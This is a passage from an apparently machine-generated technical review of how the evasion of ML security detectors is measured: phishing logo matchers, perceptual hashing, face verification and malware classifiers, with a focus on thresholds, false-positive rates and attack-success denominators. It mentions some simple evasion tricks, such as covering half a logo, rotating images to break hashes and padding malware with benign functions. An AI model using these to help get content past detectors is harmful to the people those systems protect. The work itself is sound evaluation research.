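| Hide all objects | 5,000 | 1,188 | 4,826 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| Triple jump | 2,000 | 446 | 1,346 | 67.3% | 57.9% |
| Cover half the logo's width | 1,963 | 409 | 1,018 | 51.9% | 39.2% |

For the triple jump, the corrected figure is 900/1,554. The correction is larger where the attack evades fewer inputs, because the earlier misses then make up more of the total.

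The triple jump did worse than the attack on the matcher alone, so having to fool two stages at once gives some protection. But an attacker can choose the easier attack, and hiding the objects worked on nearly every page. Hiding objects blends its changes into the page at 20% strength, and the triple jump at 50%. Some of these changes may be visible, and the success rates don't measure whether customers would still trust such a page.

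An attacker can increase the number of misses without any computation by covering part of the logo with a white rectangle. A rectangle covering a sixth of the logo made almost no difference. One covering half the width at full height raised the misses from 409 to 1,018, while one covering half the height at full width raised them only to 515.

### Why earlier tests found so little evasion

The developers of PhishIntention and a related detector, Phishpedia, had reported attack success rates of about 0%. Roh and colleagues reviewed the tests of four phishing detectors and found three kinds of fault.

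The first is masked gradients. A white-box attack uses the gradient to find the direction in which the score falls fastest. Some developers had replaced a smooth function inside their networks with a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere. A simple attack then finds no direction to follow and fails, although evading inputs still exist. Roh and colleagues broke the defence by computing the gradient as if the function were smooth and using the result against the staircase version.

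The second is weak attacks. In PhishIntention's test code, the attack dropped objects from its list once it had fooled the detector about them and did not check them again. Later steps could undo earlier successes, and the detector often returned to its normal output.

The third is the lack of end-to-end tests. Developers had attacked single neural networks, which doesn't show whether a page would get past all the stages together.

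VisualPhishNet, the oldest of the four detectors, had only the second fault. It is also a useful example of how developers choose a threshold on distances. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their network on groups of three screenshots: an anchor $a$, another page $p$ from the same website, and a page $n$ from a different one. For each group, the training reduces

$$\max\big(\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2+2.2,\;0\big),$$

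which is zero once the page from the other website is farther from the anchor than the page from the same website by a margin of 2.2 in squared distance. A new page's score is its distance to the closest stored screenshot. The training doesn't determine how small a distance should count as a match, so the developers had to choose the limit of about 8 afterwards, at the point of equal error rates.

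An equal-error threshold treats missed phishing pages and false alarms as equally common and equally harmful, which they rarely are. For operators who need fewer false alarms, the paper also reports the area under the part of the ROC curve below a 1% FPR. That area implies an average TPR of 87% over that range, or 79% when the benign pages come from 10,000 popular websites.

Close copies of a stored page, about a quarter of the correctly matched phishing pages, had distances of 0 to 2, which left them the most room below the limit. Pages with a similar layout but different content had distances of 2 to 4, and the remaining 40% had distances above 4. A loose imitation therefore starts nearer the limit and needs less alteration to evade detection, though it may also fool fewer people.

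Abdelnabi and colleagues tested robustness mostly with a single-step attack. At the stronger of two noise levels, the share of pages whose closest screenshot came from the right website fell by 22.8%, and the AUROC by 12.4%. Neither figure shows how many phishing pages moved beyond a distance of 8, because the match rate measures whether the detector identifies the right brand, which doesn't determine whether it flags the page, and the AUROC averages over all thresholds. Adversarial training reduced the two drops to 9.8% and 3.6%, but that test used the same single-step attack.

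### Perceptual hashing and the price of a looser threshold

A natural response to evasion is to accept weaker matches, and research on perceptual hashing has measured how many more false matches result. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image, often 64 to 256 bits long, that changes only slightly when the image does. Online platforms use these hashes to recognise known illegal images. Two images match if the distance between their hashes, usually the number of differing bits, is at most $T$. A larger $T$ allows weaker matches, so the platform flags more altered copies but also more unrelated images.

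*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) studied proposals to check images on people's phones before a messaging app encrypts them. The researchers tested five hashes at three thresholds each, using 100,000 stored images and another 500,000 unrelated images to measure false alarms. Their black-box attack targeted a specific threshold $T$, so they ran it separately for each one. Over ten runs with 1,000 images each, it failed on only one image, for one hash in one run.

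Loosening the threshold thus hardly changed the success rate but greatly increased false alarms. The table gives their rough estimates of how many innocent images the system would flag per day if people shared 4.5 billion images daily, the volume on WhatsApp in 2017.

| Hash | Strictest threshold | Middle threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ (256 bits) | 1 million (T = 70) | 130 million (T = 85) | 1.6 billion (T = 90) |
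| pHash (64 bits) | 2 million (T = 6) | 104 million (T = 10) | 3.3 billion (T = 14) |
| dHash (64 bits) | 3 million (T = 4) | 106 million (T = 9) | 796 million (T = 12) |

Looser thresholds forced the attacker to change images more, but the success rate doesn't reflect this because the attack could keep enlarging the change until it worked. With the change limited to 0.10 per pixel (where black is 0 and white is 1), the attack evaded PDQ at its loosest threshold for 73.4% of images, and pHash for 83.5%.

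For one hash, the cost to the attacker has an exact lower bound. The hash is a version of pHash that keeps its 64 numbers instead of rounding them to bits, and its main step is a linear map $A$ with $AA^{\top}=I$. A change $\delta$ to the image moves the hash by $A\delta$, and

$$\lVert A\delta\rVert\le\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

so the hash never moves farther than the image. To exceed $T$, the attacker needs a change of at least $T$, and a well-chosen change of about that size is enough if the pixel values stay in range. Raising $T$ from 0.6 to 1.6 therefore multiplies the attacker's minimum change by 2.7. The estimated false alarms rise from 18 million to 660 million a day, a factor of 37.

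Jain and colleagues counted an evasion when the altered image no longer matched its own original. As with logos, though, an altered image must also avoid matching any other reference to evade the detector. At practical thresholds, few altered images matched another stored image. But at the loosest threshold with 500,000 stored images, only 3.4% of the altered images avoided every match under pHash, and 23.4% did under PDQ. These low rates are hardly a success for the defence, because pHash at that threshold flagged 73% of unrelated images with just 100,000 stored images.

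The size of the database matters at strict thresholds too. PDQ's FPR at T = 70 rose roughly in proportion to the number of stored images, from about 0.02% with 100,000 to 0.11% with 500,000. For a cruder hash, aHash, it rose only from about 3.9% to 6.4%. It would have risen to about 18% if each comparison carried an independent risk of a false match. Presumably some images, perhaps very plain ones, match many references at once. An FPR for this kind of detector therefore means little without the number of references.

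### A dispute about budgets

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash on 100 images, and counted a success only if the change to the image stayed below 0.1 per pixel. The results of one of their black-box attacks depend strongly on how far the hash has to move:

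| Share of hash bits that must change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 98% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 69% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Any of these hashes can look weak or strong, depending on the row. Madden and colleagues focus on 30%, because most pairs of unrelated images differ by more than that, and conclude that PDQ is robust. But "most pairs" is a weak standard when a system compares each image with a large database. For PDQ, 30% is 77 bits. Jain and colleagues estimated 1 million false alarms a day at a threshold of 70 bits and 130 million at 85.

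The larger difference between the two studies is the number of queries allowed. Madden and colleagues allowed about 5,000 per image, whereas the earlier attack could use up to 8 million. They consider their limit realistic, but say that slow software restricted how many queries they could run. The larger limit seems more plausible for a hash that runs on the attacker's own phone, where nobody else sees the queries. The smaller limit would suit a service that runs the hash on its own servers and can block a suspicious user.

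Madden and colleagues also found that an attacker may not need queries. Rotating images by random angles changed the hash by more than 30% for every image under PhotoDNA and PDQ, and for 96% of images under NeuralHash. The test did not limit how much the image could change.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, for a defence called DualShield. DualShield slightly alters an image before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match it more firmly. When someone uploads an image, the system compares many noisy versions of the pair and takes a majority vote. Across eight hashes, all with a threshold of 20% of the bits, the average white-box ASR fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. The 11.8% is an average over three budgets, equivalent to changes of about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 per pixel, at which the ASRs were 0.09%, 4.6% and 30.8%.

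The defence cut the average black-box attack success rate from 20.6% to 1.3%, but the attacks could make at most 1,500 queries per image, even fewer than Madden and colleagues allowed. It also made some hashes worse at recognising images after ordinary edits. SSCD, for example, missed 23.6% of cropped, rotated or otherwise edited copies, up from 0.5% without the defence.

One of the eight hashes, C-PDQ, had a black-box ASR of 0% even without the defence. It also matched 100% of unrelated image pairs, so it could not distinguish copies from other images. Sun and colleagues report this but include C-PDQ in their averages. Excluding it would raise the average white-box ASR under the defence from 11.8% to 13.5%.

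The low false-match rates of the other hashes were measured on 2,000 pairs of images, not in searches of a database. HybridHash matched 0.3% of unrelated pairs under the defence. At that rate, an innocent image would match an average of 300 references in a database of 100,000. Even a hash with no false matches in 2,000 pairs could have a true rate of 0.15%, or an average of 150 matches per image in the same database. The experiment therefore shows that the defence resists these attacks at a threshold of 20%, but not that a large platform could use that threshold.

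Sun and colleagues also certify that no change smaller than about 0.3 in total can break a match. Seven of the eight hashes have the same average certified radius, 0.2993. This is the most they can certify with 5,000 noisy comparisons at the chosen noise level and confidence, so it is of little use for comparing the hashes. It is also less than a hundredth of the smallest attack budget, which is 40 in the same units.

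### Face verification and the false-accept rate

Some privacy tools alter a photo so that face-recognition systems no longer link it to the person in it. Researchers call this dodging. It succeeds when the similarity between the altered photo and a reference photo of the same person falls below the decision threshold τ. The false-accept rate, the counterpart of the FPR, is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as the same person.

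A lower false-accept rate requires a higher τ, so the same altered photos will evade at least as often. A privacy tool tested at a false-accept rate of 0.01% will therefore look at least as good as at 1%. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this dependence in *How Private is Private?* with a privacy score that uses no threshold and instead averages the dissimilarity of the embeddings over three face-recognition networks.

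The stated false-accept rate may also be wrong. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 published methods and found that ten used the same four thresholds from 2021, one for each of four networks. Those thresholds are supposed to give a false-accept rate of 1%, and they come close on faces that software has aligned and cropped, as happens in deployed systems. But most of the later methods feed the network the whole photograph or a rough crop, and on whole photographs the rate was between 2.3% and 5.4%. A τ that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and makes impersonation look easier.

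After setting τ separately for each kind of input, the researchers measured how well the alterations survive alignment. For one standard attack, the dodging rate fell from 54.8% on whole photographs to 24.3% on aligned faces. For a stronger attack of their own, it fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. They also repeated the standard attack on 300 photographs with different limits on the change per pixel:

| Largest change per pixel (of 255) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
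|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging rate, whole photograph | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Dodging rate, aligned face | 0.5% | 14.2% | 37.4% | 64.4% | 82.5% | 91.1% |
| Difference in percentage points | 2.7 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Difference in mean similarity | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.028 |

Alignment raised the similarity by about 0.03 at every budget, but its effect on the dodging rate varied by a factor of eight. A shift of 0.03 changes the decision only for photographs whose similarity is already close to the threshold τ. Nearly all the photographs have similarities well above τ at the smallest budget and below τ at the largest. A change in similarity can't be converted into an error rate without a threshold, so Parlayıcı and colleagues report the change in similarity first and the success rates beside it.

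## Experiments on malware detectors at fixed false-positive rates

Comparing two malware detectors at the same numerical threshold can make one look more robust just because its scores are higher. Suppose a developer adds 0.2 to every score and leaves τ at 0.5. An attacker then has to lower a malicious file's score by an extra 0.2. The detector also flags many more benign files, but an evasion test that uses only malware doesn't count them. Holding the FPR fixed removes the apparent gain in robustness, because τ must also rise by 0.2, so every decision is the same as before the change.

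Real defences shift scores in less obvious ways, and even the amount of training data can change the threshold τ substantially. When Li and colleagues trained a detector on fewer than 500 recent files, the τ needed for a low false-positive rate was close to 1, which made the detector unusable.

Setting each defence's τ for the same FPR creates another difficulty, because the defences then flag different malware. The ASR counts only files flagged before the attack, so the defences' ASRs have different denominators. Suppose defence A flags 90 of 100 malicious files at a 1% FPR and defence B flags 60. If an attack evades A on 30 of its flagged files and B on 6, the ASRs are 33% and 10%, but A still catches 60 files and B only 54. Suppose also that 58 of the files were flagged by both defences before the attack, which evades A on 7 of them and B on 6. On these shared files the ASRs are 12% and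 10%, so most of B's advantage came from failing to flag the files that were easiest to disguise.

Other choices of denominator make published rates even harder to compare. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.72% over all attempts and 97.24% for the same attack after leaving out files that it could not improve. *Q-MALDetect* (2026), on Linux malware, warns that comparisons with earlier attacks must account for different denominators, budgets and functionality checks. Its detector flags 5.2% of the benign files in its training data, so its evasion rates would not be comparable with rates at a 1% FPR even if the denominators matched.

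### Attacking only malware that every detector flags

Li and colleagues gave the evasion rates a common denominator by attacking only files that all the detectors in their study flag. They started from AdvDA, a detector designed for monthly retraining because malware keeps changing. It turns each program into an image and trains a neural network on malware from March to May 2024, benign files and 500 files from one recent month. During training, a second network tries to tell older files from newer ones, and the detector learns features that make this difficult, so that what it learns from the older files should also apply to the newer ones. The researchers tested each monthly update on the following month's malware, from August to December 2024.

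The experiment compared nine versions of this detector. One had no defence. Six used DART, a form of adversarial training against the white-box attack, which changes pixels by at most 2/255 or 8/255. All six trained on attacked versions of the newer files. They differed in the pixel limit and in whether the older files were left unaltered, attacked to cause wrong answers, or attacked to shift the detector's predictions as far as possible. The last two versions trained on files altered by MalGuise, the black-box attack that edits the program itself. One used altered versions of only the newer malware, and the other included altered versions of the older malware too.

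Each version got its own τ for FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, set on the same benign files. The malware that all nine versions flagged made up the shared test set:

| FPR | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97 | 54 | 85 | 257 | 130 | 623 |
| 1% | 270 | 188 | 332 | 331 | 224 | 1,345 |
| 2% | 453 | 317 | 482 | 541 | 359 | 2,152 |

The shared sets at a 0.5% FPR cover only about 9% of the dataset's 6,906 malicious files from these five months. September's set has 54 files, so one evasion changes that month's ASR by almost two percentage points.

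The choice of FPR had a large effect on ASR. One DART version, trained at 2/255 with the older files unaltered, had an average ASR of 40% at a 0.5% FPR, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. All three figures are for the weaker white-box attack, which tries to increase the detector's error as much as its budget allows without using τ, so only the threshold and the set of files changed.

Because the set of files changes with the threshold, the comparison probably understates the threshold's effect. A file that reaches the higher thresholds also reaches the lower ones, so the 623 files are all among the 2,152. These 623 have the highest detector scores and are presumably the hardest to disguise. On them alone, the ASR at a 2% FPR would probably be below 18%.

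The table below gives averages over the five months and three FPRs. Its last two columns give rough estimates of how much malware each version would miss under attack, based on the TPR and the ASR.

| Version | White-box ASR (8/255) | Black-box ASR | TPR without attack | Missed, white-box | Missed, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 100% | 39% |
| DART 2/255, older files unaltered | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 100% | 42% |
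| DART 2/255, attacked for errors | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 84% | 43% |
| DART 2/255, attacked for shifts | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 91% | 39% |
| DART 8/255, older files unaltered | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 88% | 49% |
| DART 8/255, attacked for errors | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 49% | 48% |
| DART 8/255, attacked for shifts | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 49% | 49% |
| MalGuise, newer files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 100% | 34% |
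| MalGuise, all malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 100% | 70% |

The detector trained on altered versions of all the malware had the lowest black-box ASR, but it missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. The detector trained on altered newer files had a slightly higher ASR, but its TPR was almost the same as the undefended detector's. Li and colleagues recommend this second detector as a defense against MalGuise, partly because it took 0.76 hours to train instead of 18.4.

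Training for robustness to the stronger white-box attack also reduced detection. The DART versions trained at 8/255 lost 10 to 16 percentage points of TPR, depending on the version and FPR, while those trained at 2/255 lost at most 8. Under the stronger attack, the two best versions trained at 8/255 cut the ASR from 100% to between 12% and 16%. Training at 2/255 was enough against the weaker white-box attack, where also attacking the older files during training reduced the ASR to 3.2% or 3.7%.

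Training against one attack did not help much against the other. Both versions trained on MalGuise files failed completely against the white-box attack. The DART versions had black-box ASRs of 10% to 15%, close to the undefended detector's 12.9%. The small differences among them mean little, because their monthly rates had standard deviations of about 7 to 14 percentage points.

Most files in the shared set can be disguised from some detectors, even though the undefended detector's black-box ASR is low. When Li and colleagues ran MalGuise on the set against MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at a 1% FPR. They attribute the difference to their own detector's image-based network, which is less sensitive to small local changes.

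Still, the shared set probably makes all the detectors look more robust than they are, because it leaves out malware that only some of them flag. The estimates in the last two columns are probably too low for the same reason. The weakest detector largely determines which samples the shared set contains, so adding a tenth version with a very low TPR would shrink the set and change the ASRs of the other nine, even though those detectors were the same.

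Counting misses over all malware, as Ponte and colleagues do, avoids the problem without discarding any files, but it requires attacking every file that a detector flags. A shared set of files is better for testing whether a defence makes the same file harder to disguise. Ideally, a study would report both measures.

### Stable accuracy, unstable evasion

Changing a detector's threshold can have a large effect on evasion while barely affecting accuracy. The developers of PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, reported that moving the threshold τ between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly changed its accuracy. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) cite this result in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* to justify lowering τ below its default of 0.5, and then measure how much harder evasion becomes.

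Their black-box attack, EvadeHC, sees only whether the detector accepts a file, not its score. It makes random edits and counts how many it takes before the detector accepts the file and how many before the file stops behaving maliciously, then continues from the more promising versions. At the default threshold, it found an evading version of all 500 malicious PDFs. The researchers then limited the attack to 2,500 detector queries per file:

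| PDFrate's threshold | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that evaded | 100% | 68% | 35% |

Lowering the threshold reduced the success of two other attacks even more. At τ = 0.45, an earlier attack that uses the detector's scores evaded detection on every file, and a random search did so on 91%. Dang and colleagues report success rates as low as 26% for the earlier attack and 5% for the random search as τ fell to 0.35. They also found that lowering the threshold of Hidost, another PDF detector, from 0 to −0.75 cut EvadeHC's success rate from 100% to 62%, again with at most 2,500 queries.

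Accuracy and evasion can behave so differently because they depend on different files. Take two thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$. Only unaltered files that score between them get a different decision, so

$$\big|\mathrm{Acc}(\tau_2)-\mathrm{Acc}(\tau_1)\big|\;\le\;P\big(\tau_1\le s(x)<\tau_2\big).$$

If unaltered malware mostly scores near 1 and benign files near 0, few files lie in between and accuracy hardly moves. For a fixed set of attacked files $x'$, the change in the miss rate is

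$$M'(\tau_2)-M'(\tau_1)=P\big(\tau_1\le s(x')<\tau_2\big).$$

An attack pushes scores down from 1 towards 0, so it can leave many files in the middle range, where ordinary files are rare. Dang and colleagues reran their attack for each threshold, so the second equation doesn't apply exactly to their results, but similar reasoning does. An edit that lowers a file's score from 0.9 to 0.42 evades detection at τ = 0.45 but not at τ = 0.40.

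Lowering τ can increase false positives. If half the test files are benign, an accuracy loss of 0.1 percentage points could mean an FPR 0.2 points higher, which is a lot for an operator aiming at 0.1%. The experiment covered attacks on malicious files only, so it doesn't show how many benign PDFs PDFrate would flag at τ = 0.35. The 35% is also specific to 2,500 queries, and an attacker who makes more might do better.

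*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) presents a similar flat curve for a newer malware detector. The detector splits a program into functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) and looks up the most similar ones in a database of known malicious and benign functions. It flags a function if the share of malicious code among the close matches, weighted by similarity, exceeds one threshold, and flags the whole file if the share of flagged functions exceeds another. When Karbab varied both thresholds on validation data, F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious), stayed between 0.928 and 0.960.

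| Function threshold | File threshold | F1 | Recall | Benign functions flagged | Benign files flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.941 | 96.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| 0.70 (chosen) | 0.15 | 0.960 | 94.8% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.928 | 87.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming the validation set has the same mix of malware and benign files as the whole collection. From the first row to the last, the share of missed malware rises from 3.5% to 12.8% and false alarms fall by a factor of about 14. These changes offset each other in F1, which differs by only 0.013. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.5% would need settings close to the last row. Karbab's limit on false alarms, 1% of benign functions, seems to allow an FPR of about 2% for whole files.

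The F1 curve does not measure how well the detector resists an attacker who tries to get below the thresholds. When Karbab tested AsmRAG on malware recompiled with different settings, its F1 fell from 96.8% to 94.0%, while a feature-based classifier's F1 fell from 93.2% to 76.4%. This is evidence of robustness to ordinary variation, but nobody in the test searched for a version that the detector would miss.

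The file threshold could matter a great deal to such an attacker. The file score is the number of flagged functions divided by the number of all functions considered, so adding benign functions lowers it, although the paper argues that the score resists such padding. If 60% of a file's functions are flagged, the file would need six times as many functions to fall to a threshold of 0.10, but only three times as many to fall to 0.20. According to Karbab, F1 stays within 1% of its best value for all thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20.

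### How exact is a stated FPR?

The reliability of a comparison at equal FPR depends on how accurately the thresholds were set. Li and colleagues set theirs on benign files from the earlier period's test set. They assigned half of their 16,000 benign files to that period. If they split those files as they split the malware, with three-quarters for training and one-quarter for testing, they set each threshold on about 2,000 files.

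| Stated FPR | Benign files above τ | 95% interval for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 0.24% to 0.92% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.61% to 1.5% |
| 2% | 40 | 1.4% to 2.7% |

The first two intervals overlap, so a threshold meant for 0.5% could have a higher true FPR than another detector's threshold meant for 1%. In the DART version with ASRs of 40%, 27% and 18%, each halving of the FPR raised the ASR by 9 to 13 percentage points, so an FPR that is off by nearly a factor of two could shift the ASR by roughly ten points. Comparisons among the nine versions are probably somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, because all nine used the same benign files and an unusual sample may affect them in similar ways.

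With $k$ benign files above τ, the relative standard error of the FPR is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 10% for 100 files. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) suggests a consistent rule of thumb, that the reported TPR is unlikely to be accurate if the number of test files times the desired FPR is below 100. By that standard, testing at an FPR of 0.5% requires 20,000 benign files. The paper says that the FPR in production should be at most 0.1% and preferably no more than 0.001%, and testing at 0.001% would require 10 million.

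Nguyen and colleagues mainly criticize how researchers choose the threshold τ. Every earlier malware study they knew of either read τ off the test set's ROC curve or did not explain how it was chosen. They instead set τ on validation data and then checked the FPR on the test set. The TPR at a given FPR could differ by more than 30% in relative terms between the two procedures, and the error generally grew as the FPR fell.

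The researchers used two large collections of Windows programs, EMBER2018 and a set of 20 million files from the security company Sophos. Each detector below averages the outputs of several models of the same type. As a precaution, the researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 90% of each limit, such as 0.9% for a limit of 1%.

| Detector | Target 1%: actual FPR (TPR) | Target 0.1%: actual FPR (TPR) | Target 0.01%: actual FPR (TPR) |
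|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, EMBER2018 | 1.81% (88.1%) | 0.155% (69.5%) | 0.008% (48.9%) |
| Decision trees, Sophos | 1.18% (80.6%) | 0.149% (52.6%) | 0.004% (23.0%) |
| Neural networks, Sophos | 0.87% (97.8%) | 0.097% (94.4%) | 0.009% (90.2%) |

The EMBER2018 test set has 100,000 benign files, so an FPR of 0.9% would mean about 900 false alarms, give or take 60. The detector produced 1,805, which is too many to explain by chance. The researchers derived the threshold from the training files, and all the test files appeared later. The most likely explanation is that the detector gave the newer benign files higher malware scores. Using more benign files from the older period to set the threshold would not have corrected this.

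Nguyen and colleagues propose a combined score that penalises a detector for exceeding its target $T$:

$$C=\mathrm{TPR}-\frac{\max(\mathrm{FPR}-T,\,0)}{T}.$$

The decision trees on EMBER2018 have a TPR of 88% at the 1% target but a combined score of only 0.08. How heavily to penalise an FPR above the target is a matter of judgement, and some operators would tolerate 1.8%.

Operators can guard against sampling error by setting τ more cautiously. *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector of manipulated images, uses a Neyman–Pearson rule, which limits to $\delta$ the probability that the true FPR exceeds the target $\alpha$. With $n$ benign scores, it allows at most $k$ of them above τ, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

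$$P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le k\big)\le\delta.$$

For 2,000 files, a target of 0.5% and $\delta$ = 5%, this gives $k$ = 4 instead of 10. With fewer than 598 files, no finite threshold meets the guarantee. The guarantee requires a higher τ and applies only to benign inputs from the same population as the sample, so it would not have prevented the overshoot on EMBER2018.

### Borrowed and missing thresholds

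Some studies take τ from earlier work instead of setting it themselves. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, trained a widely used malware classifier on files from 2017. They reported that τ = 0.871 gave an FPR below 0.1% and a TPR of about 93%. They had 100,000 benign test files, so about 100 of them determined the threshold, and sampling error alone would put the true FPR between roughly 0.08% and 0.12%. They had also chosen files that were fairly easy to classify, because more than 40 antivirus products flagged each malicious file and none flagged the benign ones.

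Eight years later, Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used the same threshold of 0.871 with a different classifier, trained on the 2018 EMBER data. They acknowledge that they did not recheck the threshold and that the FPR may no longer be below 0.1%. Their doubt is reasonable because the 2018 data were deliberately made harder to classify. At a target FPR of 0.1%, Nguyen and colleagues' decision trees reached a TPR of only about 70% on those data. These results don't show whether 0.871 is too high or too low for the newer classifier, so the evasion rates measured against it could be overstated or understated.

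The dataset has two parts, one with malware labelled by family and one with malware labelled by type. Košťál and Jureček ran six configurations of attack programs on the files and usually kept the altered version with the lowest score, so an evasion counts if any of the six configurations succeeded. They did not test whether the altered files still work.

| | Labelled by family | Labelled by type |
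|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| ASR among those files | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Miss rate before the attack | 57.9% | 26.2% |
| Miss rate after the attack | 92.5% | 93.5% |

The attack has a higher ASR on the family-labelled files than on the type-labelled files, but it raises the miss rate by only 35 percentage points, compared with 67, because the classifier already missed more than half of the family-labelled malware before the attack. The attack also caused the classifier to flag 3,001 family-labelled files that it had missed before they were altered. Nearly all of these came from an attack program aimed at a different classifier.

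Košťál and Jureček publish the classifier's score for every file, so others can find a threshold with a known FPR and recount the evasions. This works better for higher thresholds than for lower ones, because one of the attack programs, MAB-Malware, stops when a file evades detection and then undoes any unnecessary changes.

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček et al., 2026) compares three versions of a classifier: an ordinary one, one retrained once on attacked files, and one retrained over several rounds of new attacks. For a malware family called Strab, the evasion rate fell from 77.4% to 45.3% and then to 1.9%. The paper does not state a threshold or an FPR for this comparison.

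For Strab, retraining made evasion rarer without causing more false alarms. The published accuracy, precision and recall fit a test set of 53 malicious and 47 benign files, with four false alarms for the ordinary classifier, two after one round of retraining and one after several. The FPR thus fell from about 8.5% to 2.1%. To match the lower FPR, the ordinary classifier would need a higher τ and would probably be evaded even more often.

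With so few files, however, the numbers are imprecise. The 1.9% is one file out of 53. Jurečková and colleagues report no evasions for the other two families after several rounds, but with about 50 malicious files each, the true rate could still be around 6%. One more false alarm on the Strab test set would double the most robust version's FPR to about 4%.

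## Curves over attack steps and training steps

A measured evasion rate also depends on when the researchers stopped attacking or training. In Jurečková and colleagues' experiment on the Strab family, the evasion rate was far lower after several rounds of retraining than after one. Three kinds of curve show this dependence. They are easy to confuse because all three have "steps" on the horizontal axis.

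| Curve | One step is | What stays fixed | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack curve | one change to a single input | the classifier | the input's score |
| Attacker-training curve | one update of the attacker's model | the classifier | evasion rate on test inputs |
| Classifier-training curve | one update of the classifier | the attack used to measure it | robustness on test inputs |

A plateau means different things in attack curves and training curves. When an attack curve flattens, the search has stopped finding lower scores. It may have found the lowest score the budget allows, or it may be stuck, as Biggio and colleagues' search was in regions where a neural network's scores were almost constant.

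When an attacker-training curve flattens, the attacker's model has stopped improving. This may be because the permitted changes can't disguise the remaining inputs. But many training programs also make each update smaller as training goes on, which flattens the curve regardless of the classifier.

A flat classifier-training curve means further training no longer changes the result of one attack. Another attack may still succeed, and the classifier's error on its training data may still be falling.

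The steps of an attack can also use up the attacker's budget, meaning the amount of change allowed to the input. In an attack on pixels with a fixed limit per pixel, 200 steps allow a more thorough search than 100 but no larger change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), by contrast, the attack changes about one byte per step. Its target is Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right malware scanner. Changing fewer than three bytes made Magika misidentify over half of the files, and changing five made it misidentify 90%. Because more steps alter the file more, this curve can't be compared with one for a fixed budget.

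### How a gradual drift becomes a sudden evasion

Suppose a phisher alters a logo whose similarity to the stored one starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.005 every 10 steps. After $t$ steps the similarity is

$$s(t)=0.95-0.0005\,t.$$

At step 160, the similarity falls to 0.87, the threshold of the phishing detector that Roh and colleagues attacked, and the logo evades detection from the next step on. With τ = 0.80, the same logo needs 300 steps. A researcher who stops at step 200, when the similarity is 0.85, will report an evasion at τ = 0.87 and a robust detector at τ = 0.80. Yet the logo changes by the same amount at step 160 as at every other step.

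With many logos, the jump spreads out into an S-shaped curve, because logos with a lower starting similarity cross τ earlier. If $F(z)$ is the share of logos that start below similarity $z$, and all of them drift at the same speed, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(t)=F(\tau+0.0005\,t).$$

The table assumes that the starting similarities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.015.

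| Attack step | 100 | 160 | 200 | 240 | 300 | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| ASR at τ = 0.87 | 2% | 50% | 91% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR at τ = 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% |

At either threshold, the ASR climbs from 16% to 84% within 60 steps, while the mean similarity falls by only 0.03. The steepness depends on the drift speed and on how much the starting scores vary, so a steep climb alone doesn't show that the detector suddenly broke down. With half the spread in starting scores, the same climb would take 30 steps. Roh and colleagues' success rates against an object detector, 47.6% after 100 steps and about 95% from 400 steps on, look like the upper half of such a curve.

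Real scores rarely fall in a straight line. If the similarity levelled off at 0.82, extra steps would never produce an evasion at τ = 0.80. At step 200, the ASR at that threshold would be 0% both for this attack and for the one that needs 100 more steps, so telling a stalled attack from a slow one requires the scores.

### Training attackers against frozen detectors

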